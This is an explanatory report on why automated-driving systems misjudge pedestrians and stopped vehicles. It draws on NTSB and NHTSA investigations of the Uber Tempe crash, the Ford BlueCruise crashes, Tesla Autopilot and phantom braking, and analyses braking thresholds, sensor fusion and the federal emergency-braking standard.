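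The method works only if the classifier's probabilities reflect its actual uncertainty. If the classifier had given "pedestrian" one chance in 10,000, the same sideways movement would have raised it only to about one in 2,000, too little to affect the car's speed. The nearly all-or-nothing scores in the Lyft data would cause this problem. Treating every reading as independent evidence is also risky, because successive images of the same object from the same angle tend to repeat the same error. Angelova and Mihaylova describe a related problem in filters that represent the possibilities with a limited set of samples. All the samples may end up in one class, and since a target cannot change class, the filter cannot recover if that class is wrong. Running a separate filter for each class avoids this.

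Four years before the crash, Romero-Cano, Agamennoni and Nieto applied joint tracking and classification to street scenes in *A Variational Approach to Simultaneous Tracking and Classification of Multiple Objects* (2014). They learned motion models for cars, cyclists and pedestrians from recorded trajectories and tested the method on stereo images taken from a moving car. The method estimated each object's motion and class together with the links between detections. In one example, it lost a car behind an obstruction and then recovered it because the car's motion before and after was consistent.

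Joint tracking and classification is one of several ways to keep more than one possibility open. Another is the interacting multiple model filter, an older method that also runs several motion models at once and weights them by how well they fit. Mei, Shan and Wang (2004), in *Comments on "Joint target tracking and classification using radar and ESM sensors"*, argued that Challa and Pulford's filter had no theoretical advantage over it. Gautam and colleagues used an interacting multiple model filter with models for standing still, moving steadily and accelerating. A third approach is to track everything without a class and classify the finished track, as Teichman and Thrun did with lidar data from suburban streets in *Tracking-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*.

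A simpler fix would be to keep the label stable. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* links detections regardless of class and then gives the track its most frequent label. At Tempe this would have preserved Herzberg's tracking history, but it could not have classified her as a pedestrian, because the software never gave her that label. Her most frequent label might well have been "other", a class that the software treated as stationary.

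Most of the evidence that passing on class probabilities helps comes from forecasting tests and simulation. Ivanovic and colleagues fed the probabilities into an existing path predictor and got better forecasts when the classification was wrong, without losing accuracy overall. Shah and colleagues compared two combinations of predictor and planner in simulated traffic that responded to the car's actions. The combination that passed on perception uncertainty performed better in complex scenarios.

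### What Uber changed

By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing on public roads, its software used all of an object's previous locations to predict its path, even if the label had changed. The NTSB reports that the software combined these locations with the possible goals of the object's current class. Uber also changed how the software fused sensor data to take tracking history into account. That may have addressed the earlier loss of history at Tempe, when the lidar took over from the radar.

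The change fixed the reset directly. It is less clear whether it also made goals less dominant, because the *Vehicle Automation Report* does not explain how the new software weighed a goal based on an object's class against movement that contradicted it. Uber reran the crash data with the new software and reported a correct forecast, but the software included other changes, so the rerun does not isolate the effect of this one.

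### When two objects share a track

The strongest reason to reset a track is that its history may belong to a different object. Suppose a cyclist rides past a person standing at the kerb, and the tracker attaches the person's next detection to the cyclist's track. If the tracker keeps the history, the person appears to be moving at cycling speed. It might also give someone who steps out from behind a parked car the car's history of standing still. Gautam and colleagues warn that such mix-ups lead to "egregious errors". Even with their best method, the velocity error exceeded 1 metre per second for about 2% of pedestrian observations.

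A change of label is a poor test of whether the tracker has confused two objects. If the tracker swapped two pedestrians as they passed each other, both would still be labelled "pedestrian", and Uber's rule would not have reset either one's history. But the rule would erase the history of a single object whose label was unstable, as it did at Tempe, where all the changing labels belonged to one person.

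Position is usually better evidence than the label of whether a detection comes from the same object. Suppose, again for illustration, that a new detection lies 0.2 metres from where the track predicted it, with a typical error of 0.2 metres in each direction. An unrelated object could have appeared anywhere within 4 metres, the search radius that Gautam and colleagues used. The detection's position is then about 120 times as likely if it comes from the same object. Suppose the label has also changed, which happens in one reading in ten for this unstable object but in two out of three cases when the object is different. That change favours a different object by a factor of about 7, so the combined evidence still favours the same object by about 18 to 1.

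In a crowd, it can be much harder to tell whether a new detection is the tracked person, because someone else may be standing where the track predicts. The software can then keep both possibilities, continuing the old track and starting a new one, and plan for the more dangerous of the two. It can also keep the old speed estimate but treat it as less certain. Romero-Cano and colleagues give each detection a probability of belonging to each track, so an ambiguous detection has less influence on any one track.

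Tracks that depend on labels are still in use. *CLIFT* (2026) notes that linking detections over time remains the default for three-dimensional tracking, and that the rules for starting and ending tracks can matter more than the rules for linking them. In the open-source driving software Autoware, the *multi_object_tracker* runs its pedestrian and bicycle models side by side so that a track can continue when the label changes between the two. However, its default settings sort detections into three groups that cannot share a track: unknown objects; cars and larger vehicles; and motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. Uber's software gave Herzberg labels from all three groups. Under Autoware's defaults, a detection labelled "bicycle" could not continue a track that began as "vehicle" or "unknown". The old track would last for a second without new detections, and could resume if the label switched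 back within that time. Autoware also estimates the velocity of unknown objects but by default does not pass it on.

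## Why do driver-assistance systems hit stopped vehicles?

Cars with partial driving automation have repeatedly driven into stopped vehicles without slowing down, even though a car stopped in a traffic lane seems like an easier problem than a pedestrian crossing one. The system doesn't need to predict the stopped car's path, and the car's class hardly matters, because any large object in the lane is a reason to brake. The best-documented cases of such collisions are two crashes in early 2024, eight days apart, in which Ford Mustang Mach-E SUVs running BlueCruise killed three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered before impact.

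### San Antonio and Philadelphia

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford was travelling east in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the speed limit. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The NTSB could not establish why, although the Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times Texas's legal limit. The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the Ford hit it, according to her varying estimates.

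At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Ford was travelling north at about 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra and the Elantra driver was getting out when the Ford struck, and both men died. The road curved right over a slight crest, which restricted the view, but the clear view was still at least 524 feet, about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed. The stopped cars stood between two street lamps, with little direct light. Shortly before the crash, the driver of a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers further on.

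Investigators learned much more about what the car's sensors registered in the Philadelphia crash than in the San Antonio crash, because the Philadelphia car's BlueCruise module worked. In San Antonio the module, which should have stored sensor data and camera images, recorded nothing of the crash. Other modules showed only that automatic emergency braking (AEB) was on and that the car never requested braking.

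### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The module stored readings five times a second for the last two seconds before impact. The readings below come from fused camera and radar data and describe only the lead vehicle, the one ahead in the Ford's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Lead vehicle | Distance ahead | Position relative to the Ford | Confidence (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Moving | 71 m | 4.65 m to the right | 0 |
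| 1.8 | Moving | 71 m | 5.05 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | – | – | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stationary | 15 m | 0.45 m to the left | 0 |
| 0.2 | Stationary | 8 m | 0.75 m to the left | 0 |
| 0 | Stationary | 0 m | 0.95 m to the left | 0 |

Throughout these two seconds, the forward camera on its own reported no threat, and its self-checks found nothing blocking it. The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

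The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis. The module logged a time to collision of 7.3 seconds. Dividing 71 metres by 7.3 seconds gives a closing speed of about 9.7 metres per second, or 22 mph, so the other car was travelling at about 49 mph. A parked car at that distance would have given a time to collision of just over 2 seconds. The word "moving" is weak evidence by itself, because the module also stores it as a default when it detects no vehicle.

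At that moment the Elantra was about 64 metres ahead of the Ford. The fused data therefore included a car in the next lane, 7 metres further away than the Elantra, but not the Elantra itself. The module stores only one lead vehicle, so the software may still have been tracking the Elantra as a secondary object. That explanation doesn't fit the next six readings well. The Genesis no longer appeared in the log and the Elantra was the nearest car in the lane, yet the module stored the value it uses when the sensors detect no vehicle within 150 metres.

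This gap probably mattered more than the low confidence that followed it. Suppose the Ford could brake at 1 g, about as hard as such a car can brake on a dry road, and needed 0.2 seconds to build up that force. It would then have needed a little under 60 metres to stop, and it was that far from the Elantra about 1.8 seconds before impact. Braking from 1 second before impact would have cut the collision speed from 72 mph to about 50 mph. Braking from 0.4 seconds before impact, when the Elantra first appeared in the log, would have cut it only to about 67 mph.

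The module also saved one low-resolution camera image (120 by 160 pixels) per second. The image from 2 seconds before impact shows only distant lights or reflectors. The next shows a car in the left lane about 100 feet away and what appears to be a person beside it. Investigators could make out the Elantra in this second image, which was taken when the camera system was reporting no threat. But they knew what to look for, and software that must decide within a fraction of a second has a harder task.

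### Did the radar detect the Elantra alone?

The NTSB concluded that the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar, because the fused data contained a stationary vehicle and the camera reported no threat. A radar-only detection may not have been enough to trigger AEB.

This is a reasonable inference, but the published data aren't enough to confirm it. The investigators list camera signals and fused signals among the stored data, but no separate radar signal. The camera's entry concerns threats, so its software could have registered a vehicle without rating it as a threat and still contributed something to the fused detection.

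The late warning is also hard to explain. FCW on these cars can act on radar alone when the object is moving, but the log lists the Elantra as stationary, so by this description a radar-only detection should not have triggered a warning either. The NTSB takes the warning request as a sign that FCW needs less certainty than AEB. That may be right, but it doesn't explain which sensor made the detection certain enough for a warning. Nobody knows whether the alert reached the driver, and with 0.2 seconds left it could not have helped her.

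AEB required a confidence score of 5, and the Elantra got a 0. That does not necessarily mean the software failed to detect the Elantra, because the Genesis also got a 0 even though the same software had logged its position and a plausible speed. The NTSB calls the number a detection confidence in its data table, but its analysis refers to low confidence that the stationary vehicle was a threat. If the score rates threats, 0 was reasonable for the Genesis, which was moving out of the way, and a bad mistake only for the Elantra. The score may also stay at 0 until the software begins preparing to brake. The log has no reading above 0 to compare, so it does not show what the score measured.

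### Why stationary vehicles are hard to pick out

Radar separates objects well when they move at different speeds. A car travelling at 71 mph was closing on the Genesis at 22 mph, which distinguished the Genesis from fixed objects. The car was closing on the stopped Elantra at 71 mph, the same speed at which it was closing on every sign, barrier and bridge support straight ahead. The NTSB notes that, because of the resulting false detections, manufacturers may delay or refuse emergency braking for a stationary object that only the radar has detected.

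The direction of a radar reflection could help distinguish a car from a bridge, but the difference in angle is small at long range. From 150 metres away, a sign mounted 5 metres higher than the radar is less than 2 degrees above the horizontal, and a radar with coarse resolution may not be able to tell it from a car on the road below. At 50 metres the angle is nearly 6 degrees, which makes the two easier to tell apart, but a car at highway speed can't stop in that distance.

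A camera doesn't have this problem, but it needs contrast. Ford's owner's manual warns that the system has limited ability to detect vehicles without tail lights at night. Darkness may well have hidden the Elantra until it was close. Darkness is a weaker explanation for San Antonio, where roadside lamps lit all the lanes and the Honda probably had its lights on.

Higher speed leaves less time to resolve these doubts. The Ford's module logs vehicles up to 150 metres away. If that is roughly the useful range of the sensors, the San Antonio car had 4.5 seconds from the Honda coming into range to the impact. It needed the last 1.9 seconds to stop, which left about 2.6 seconds to detect the Honda, confirm that it was a vehicle in the lane and decide to brake. At 25 mph, the car would have taken more than 13 seconds to cover the same 150 metres and needed less than 1 second of that for braking.

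A vehicle in front can hide a stopped one until much of the time to react is gone. In what engineers call a cut-out, the lead vehicle swerves away from the stopped one. The car behind had been following a moving target at a safe distance, and now has to detect and confirm a stationary one at close range. This may have happened in Philadelphia, but the NTSB could not tell, because two seconds of data did not show when the Genesis changed lanes. It ruled out a cut-out in San Antonio, because the witness's car was at least several seconds ahead and the Ford was not directly behind it. The Ford had a long, open view of a lit road and still did not brake, so cut-outs can't be the whole explanation.

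### What Ford expected of the system

Ford's representatives told investigators that they would not have expected current camera and radar systems to brake in such conditions. They said the combination of high speed, a stationary vehicle, other vehicles manoeuvring nearby and darkness would leave AEB without enough confidence to identify the target and act. Ford has an interest in presenting the failure as a limit of the industry's technology. The NTSB did not test other manufacturers' cars in the same conditions, but it agreed that the crashes were probably beyond what the Fords' systems could handle.

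Ford's design also left only AEB to brake for stopped vehicles above 65 mph. Adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that controls speed, normally slows the car for slower traffic ahead. Above that speed, however, Ford designed it not to slow for any vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving, because of concern about false alarms. Both Fords were travelling faster than 65 mph, so the cruise control would have kept its speed even if the sensors had detected the Honda and the Elantra perfectly from 150 metres away. Hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph, so drivers could have their hands off the wheel between 65 and 80 mph.

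Drivers could not have learned this from the owner's manual. It states that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but doesn't mention the 65 mph rule and describes AEB as working for stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed. Experience could mislead them too. When traffic ahead brakes to a halt within sensor range, the system has already registered those vehicles as moving, so the rule does not apply to them. A driver who has watched the car slow for many such queues might reasonably expect it to slow for a car that broke down ten minutes earlier.

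### The system's judgement of the driver

Both Fords monitored the driver's attention by using a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver was looking. In both crashes, the software rated an inattentive driver as attentive.

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between. Ford's software gave an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a single 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer, so the software rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. It had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB estimates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Under the current criteria of Euro NCAP, a European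 car safety rating programme, software must detect ten seconds of looking away within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count.

In the Philadelphia crash, the driver-monitoring software was more confident but still wrong. It registered the driver's gaze as on the windshield for the whole five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence, so nothing triggered an alert. An image from the same camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car, and whenever he looked at a phone held there, the software classified his gaze as directed at the windshield. The camera could not detect an object between the wheel and the windshield. The software may have estimated the Philadelphia driver's gaze direction quite accurately, but it wrongly treated that direction as proof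 of attention. She was also drunk, with an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, and Ford had not designed the monitoring to detect impairment.

Even brief lapses matter, because people are bad at spotting rare hazards. In a simulator study cited by the NTSB (Horrey and Wickens, 2007), drivers looked at a display inside the car and then responded to a hazard about 2.5 seconds away. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. In laboratory tests by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), when hazards appeared in only 1% of short driving scenes, viewers missed 57% of them, even though the hazards were obvious. Hazards are similarly rare for a driver whose car has handled every previous mile.

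### The Autopilot investigation

Two crashes are too few to show how common this failure is. The largest official collection of similar cases comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The agency opened it after Teslas hit vehicles or people at scenes where emergency crews were working. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises the agency's review of 956 crashes, from January 2018 to August 2023, in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant, or the evidence was inconclusive. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. Most of the other crashes it kept involved a loss of grip on a slippery road or a driver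 who had switched off the automatic steering without noticing.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency had enough data to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

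The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes, but few of the drivers used this time to brake or steer. In 82% of the 135 cases with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In 78%, the driver steered less than a second before impact or not at all.

These numbers are strong evidence that such crashes do not mostly involve hazards that appear too late for anyone to react. They are much weaker evidence about perception, because they measure what a person could have seen rather than what Tesla's sensors registered. NHTSA also does not break the crashes down by whether the software missed the object, detected it with low confidence, or detected it but did not respond. The agency mainly wanted to know whether Autopilot kept drivers engaged, and Tesla's December 2023 recall addressed the same problem. The 211 crashes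 involve pedestrians and crossing vehicles as well as stopped ones. They cannot be used to calculate a crash rate, partly because Tesla's remote data mostly covered crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices.

The NTSB had already investigated four Tesla crashes of this general kind:

- In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Model S hit a truck that was crossing the highway. It was the first fatal crash involving partial automation that the agency investigated, and in 37 minutes of Autopilot use the car had registered the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.
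- In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Model S hit a fire truck parked on a freeway after the vehicle ahead of the Tesla had moved out of the lane.
- In Mountain View, California, two months later, a Model X steered out of its lane into a highway barrier while its driver was playing a game on his phone.
- In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a Model 3 drove into the side of a truck crossing its path, much as in Williston.

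The Culver City crash most resembles the Ford crashes because it involved a stationary vehicle and a lead vehicle that moved away. The trucks in Florida were moving across the road, and radar measures almost no speed in that direction. This may help explain why crossing trucks and stopped cars caused similar trouble. But radar's limits can't explain all such crashes. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer. According to NHTSA, an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it. Tesla had stopped fitting radar to new Model Ys in North America two years earlier, so the car was relying on its cameras.

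### Good test results at lower speeds

The 2022 Mach-E did well in the main AEB tests, all of which included a stopped vehicle, but none of the organisations had tested it at speeds close to those of the two crashes. The table compares the top speeds of the stopped-vehicle tests with the crash speeds. The stopping distances assume the same braking as before, which reaches 1 g after 0.2 seconds.

| Test or crash | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
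|---|---|---|
| US New Car Assessment Program, AEB | 25 mph | 9 m |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), until 2025 | 25 mph | 9 m |
| IIHS, from April 2025 | 43 mph | 23 m |
| Euro NCAP | 50 mph | 30 m |
| Philadelphia crash | 72 mph | 59 m |
| San Antonio crash | 75 mph | 64 m |

A car that passes a test at 25 mph can recognise a stopped vehicle from about 9 metres away. To avoid the Honda, the Ford would have had to recognise it at night from seven times that distance. The NTSB concluded from the test results that, at the posted limit of 45 mph, the Philadelphia Ford's systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. That seems right as far as speed goes, although only some of these tests included 45 mph in their speed range.

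Euro NCAP has since introduced harder tests. In its cut-out test, a hidden vehicle comes into view two or three seconds before the test car would hit it, but the test car travels at no more than 56 mph and the hidden vehicle is moving. In a separate test of adaptive cruise control, the car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 81 mph, faster than either Ford was going. A car with Ford's 65 mph rule would not slow down under cruise control in the fastest of these runs. Euro NCAP has not run the cut-out tests on any Mach-E, and neither the US government's rating programme nor the IIHS tests adaptive cruise control.

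### The federal braking standard

In 2021 Congress ordered the US Department of Transportation to set minimum standards for FCW and AEB. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency proposed a rule in June 2023 and issued the final version in May 2024. The standard, FMVSS 127, requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, even a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, AEB must activate, but the standard doesn't specify how much it must reduce the impact speed. The requirements also apply in the dark with low-beam headlights.

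Under this standard, the Philadelphia Ford would have had to stop in time if it had been travelling at the 45 mph limit. At the two cars' actual speeds, their AEB would only have had to activate. Braking could still greatly reduce the risk of serious injury. To meet the 62 mph requirement, a car must start braking about 146 feet before the obstacle. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph that braked from the same point would hit at about 39 mph, reducing the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. But the standard does not guarantee braking that early at 74 mph. If the system activated 0.4 seconds before impact, the car would still hit at nearly 70 mph, and the small speed reduction alone would not violate the standard.

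The standard is due to take effect for most new vehicles in September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving that date to September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes a proposal that is still open to public comment, although its headline presents the extension as done. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, explains that the 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the change. A court challenge to the standard is on hold in the meantime.

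The agency's main reason for the delay was that AEB systems in preliminary government tests of 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA published no figures with this statement, but the results support Ford's claim that the weakness extends beyond one manufacturer, and they suggest that three more model years had not removed it. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially hard to understand when the same department was speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

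IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB) to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. Until FMVSS 127 takes effect, no federal standard requires these systems to brake for a stopped car at highway speed.

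## Why do these systems hold back from braking when unsure?

Unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash, and an owner whose car has braked for a shadow may switch the function off. Developers therefore require some level of certainty before the software brakes. Raising that level reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards. Jones describes the same trade-off for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. An earlier warning gives the driver more time to avoid a real hazard, but it is more likely to be unnecessary, and frequent unnecessary warnings erode drivers' trust.

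### The braking threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, C_false the cost of braking for nothing, and C_miss the extra cost of not braking for a real hazard. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, because the hazard may not exist. Carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Braking is the better choice when the second cost is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

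*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If hitting a stopped car is 1,000 times as bad as one needless hard stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. This means braking even for some hazards that are almost certainly not there.

That holds if nobody else can prevent the crash, but in a Level 2 car the driver may prevent it. If drivers avoid 995 of every 1,000 hazards that the system ignores, the average harm from a miss falls from 1,000 to 5 and the threshold rises to 1 in 6, or about 17%. If distracted drivers avoid only 800, the harm is 200 and the threshold is about 0.5%. A threshold that suits attentive drivers is therefore more than thirty times too high for distracted ones. In principle, the software could lower its threshold whenever the driver looked away, but that would not have helped in the two Ford crashes, because the monitoring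 software rated both drivers as attentive.

The rule also allows only two choices, braking now or not at all. In practice, a car can often wait for another reading, which adds little risk while the hazard is far away but a great deal once the car reaches the last point from which it can stop.

### Why most alarms can be false

Real hazards are so rare that even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms. In an illustrative case, a car's radar picks up 1,000 stationary objects an hour, such as signs, barriers and bridges. The software mistakes one in every 100,000 of them for a stopped vehicle in the lane. A real stopped vehicle appears in the lane once every 1,000 hours, and the software always detects it.

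In 1,000 hours, the radar picks up a million harmless objects. The software judges 99.999% of them correctly, but the other ten cause false alarms. There is one real alarm in the same period, so only 1 alarm in 11, or about 9%, is real. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) made this point about driver warnings.

With the costs assumed above, a 9% chance easily justifies hard braking in a car with no driver or a distracted one, but not in a car with an attentive driver. Someone who drives for an hour a day would get a needless hard stop about every 100 days and a useful one less than once every two and a half years. A fleet of 700,000 such cars would make about 7,000 needless stops a day.

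### Adding a second sensor

A camera can check the radar's alarms. Suppose the car brakes only when both sensors agree. In daylight, the camera confirms 95% of the real stopped vehicles and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. At night, it confirms only half of the real vehicles. In the last row, the camera wrongly confirms 20% of the false alarms because the same thing often misleads both sensors. For example, a bridge can reflect radar and also cast a dark shadow on the road.

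| Alarms in 1,000 hours | Real | False | Share that are real | Real vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 1 | 10 | 9% | 0% |
| Radar and camera, daylight | 0.95 | 0.1 | 90% | 5% |
| Radar and camera, night | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% | 50% |
| Radar and camera, shared errors | 0.95 | 2 | 32% | 5% |

In daylight, the second sensor removes 99% of the false alarms and misses few real vehicles. At night, the remaining alarms are almost as likely to be correct, so a developer who mainly tracked false alarms would notice little change, even though the system misses half of the stopped vehicles. Ford's rule that AEB could brake only at the highest confidence rating carries this kind of risk.

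A system can also check a detection against earlier readings and its location. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) announced software that could brake on radar alone, and called false alarms "the big problem" with doing so. The hollow base of a discarded drink can reflects radar so strongly that it can look like a large obstacle. Tesla planned to filter out spurious reflections by comparing successive radar snapshots, taken every tenth of a second. For overhead signs and bridges, its cars would first record where they would have braked. If several cars then drove safely past the object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless ones. Such a list lowers the estimated chance of a hazard at a known location. The lower estimate is usually right, but a car that broke down directly beneath a listed sign could be hard to distinguish from the sign.

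### Uber's one-second wait

Uber told NTSB investigators that it feared false alarms would cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers", so it made the software in the Tempe crash wait before braking in an emergency. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. It then held back its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

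If the danger remained after one second, the software braked up to its limits, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact.

For a stationary obstacle, this procedure could almost never lead to hard braking. By definition, the permitted braking could not prevent the crash in an emergency. After another second at nearly the same speed, the car was closer and needed to brake even harder. The collision could become avoidable only if the obstacle moved, the software revised its estimate or the car found a way around. The wait therefore filtered out false alarms, but it also prevented hard braking in many real emergencies.

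Uber relied on the operator to cover those cases, but the NTSB points out that the software gave no alert when the wait began. Uber had also disabled Volvo's AEB while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies.

The fear of needless braking was reasonable. Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these 25 followed needless braking, so the figures don't show that false alarms caused them.

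### How much the wait mattered at Tempe

The following calculations apply basic mechanics to Uber's limits and the logged speeds; the NTSB did not publish them. At the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s². The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so even if it had braked immediately, the SUV would have reached Herzberg before or just as its braking reached that maximum.

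From 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the SUV would have travelled 25.7 metres and slowed to 15.1 m/s while the braking built up. It would then have needed another 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.3 metres to stop, for a total of 42 metres. A car moving at 20 m/s covers that distance in about 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin that long before impact. At that time, the software labelled Herzberg a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

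The SUV was about 22 metres from her and already slowing gently for its turn when the software recognised the emergency. The last column shows how fast the SUV would have been going at the point of impact if it had started braking immediately. The final row assumes that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach the 0.92 g that police calculated the SUV could achieve on that road.

| Braking limits | Distance to stop from 20 m/s | Speed at the point of impact |
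|---|---|---|
| Uber's limits at the time | 42 m | 31 mph |
| Jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | 32 m | 22 mph |
| Full capability of the SUV | 24 m | Less than 5 mph |

The actual impact speed was 39 mph. Removing only the wait and the ban on braking to lessen an impact would have cut the collision's energy by more than a third. Uber's limits on braking and jerk mattered more than the wait. Without them, the SUV could have almost stopped, and Herzberg would have had nearly a second longer to move out of the way. But the software would have had to begin full emergency braking at the first sign of danger, after being wrong about her for more than four seconds.

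The NTSB accepted that a brief wait might be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It criticized Uber for combining the wait with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, which left fewer layers of protection.

### Removing the wait

Uber shortened the wait in stages, testing the effect of each change, and then removed it. By December 2018, the software braked even when it could only lessen an impact. Uber had also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which cut the time needed to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² to 0.35 seconds. Uber told the NTSB that hard braking for falsely detected emergencies had not increased at its new maximum test speed of 25 mph.

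This suggests that Uber could do without the wait at low speed, but it is weak evidence about 45 mph. Under the new limits, a car at 25 mph can stop in about 11 metres, so the software can wait until it is close to an object before deciding whether to brake, while at 45 mph it has to decide from 32 metres away. The evidence is also limited because Uber was testing on a single one-mile loop and had changed other parts of the software at the same time.

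### Phantom braking in Teslas

Drivers call unneeded automatic braking "phantom braking." NHTSA opened an investigation into it (PE22-002) on 16 February 2022, after complaints about 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3s and Model Ys rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314. The investigation covered about 695,000 cars. It included braking by Tesla's adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but not automatic emergency braking.

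According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency eventually received 1,182 complaints directly and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or about 25,900 without duplicates. Typically, a car traveling at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

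Some of the data were consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The agency did not say that the switch caused the braking, but it is a plausible explanation. Dropping radar eliminates false echoes from bridges and signs, but it also removes a sensor that could show that a shadow is not solid.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without a recall. It had found no collisions, the cars had stayed in their lanes, and the braking had not brought following vehicles close enough to hit them. Tesla had issued two software updates in early 2022 that addressed the problem, and reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said closing the case did not mean there was no defect.

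The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often phantom braking occurred, because complaints rose with news coverage and when the investigation opened. The absence of crashes is more informative, since a driver hit from behind would have had more reason to complain. It suggests that C_false is small when the braking is brief and an attentive driver can override it.

### When needless braking causes crashes

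Other investigations found more serious consequences. Part of the difference may be that the Honda cases involve automatic emergency braking (AEB), which usually brakes harder than cruise control.

| Vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Injuries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 | 47 | 112 | Upgraded in April 2024 |
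| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | 8 | Upgraded after a preliminary evaluation |
| Zoox | 4 | 4 | 3 | Recall in March 2025 |

The CR-V and Accord investigation covers nearly 3 million vehicles, according to AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency can seek a recall. NHTSA counted 93 incidents involving injury but only 47 crashes, so in many cases the braking itself may have caused the injury. These are allegations, and some of the braking may have had a cause the driver did not notice. The smaller investigation covers similar complaints about cars from model years 2019 to 2022.

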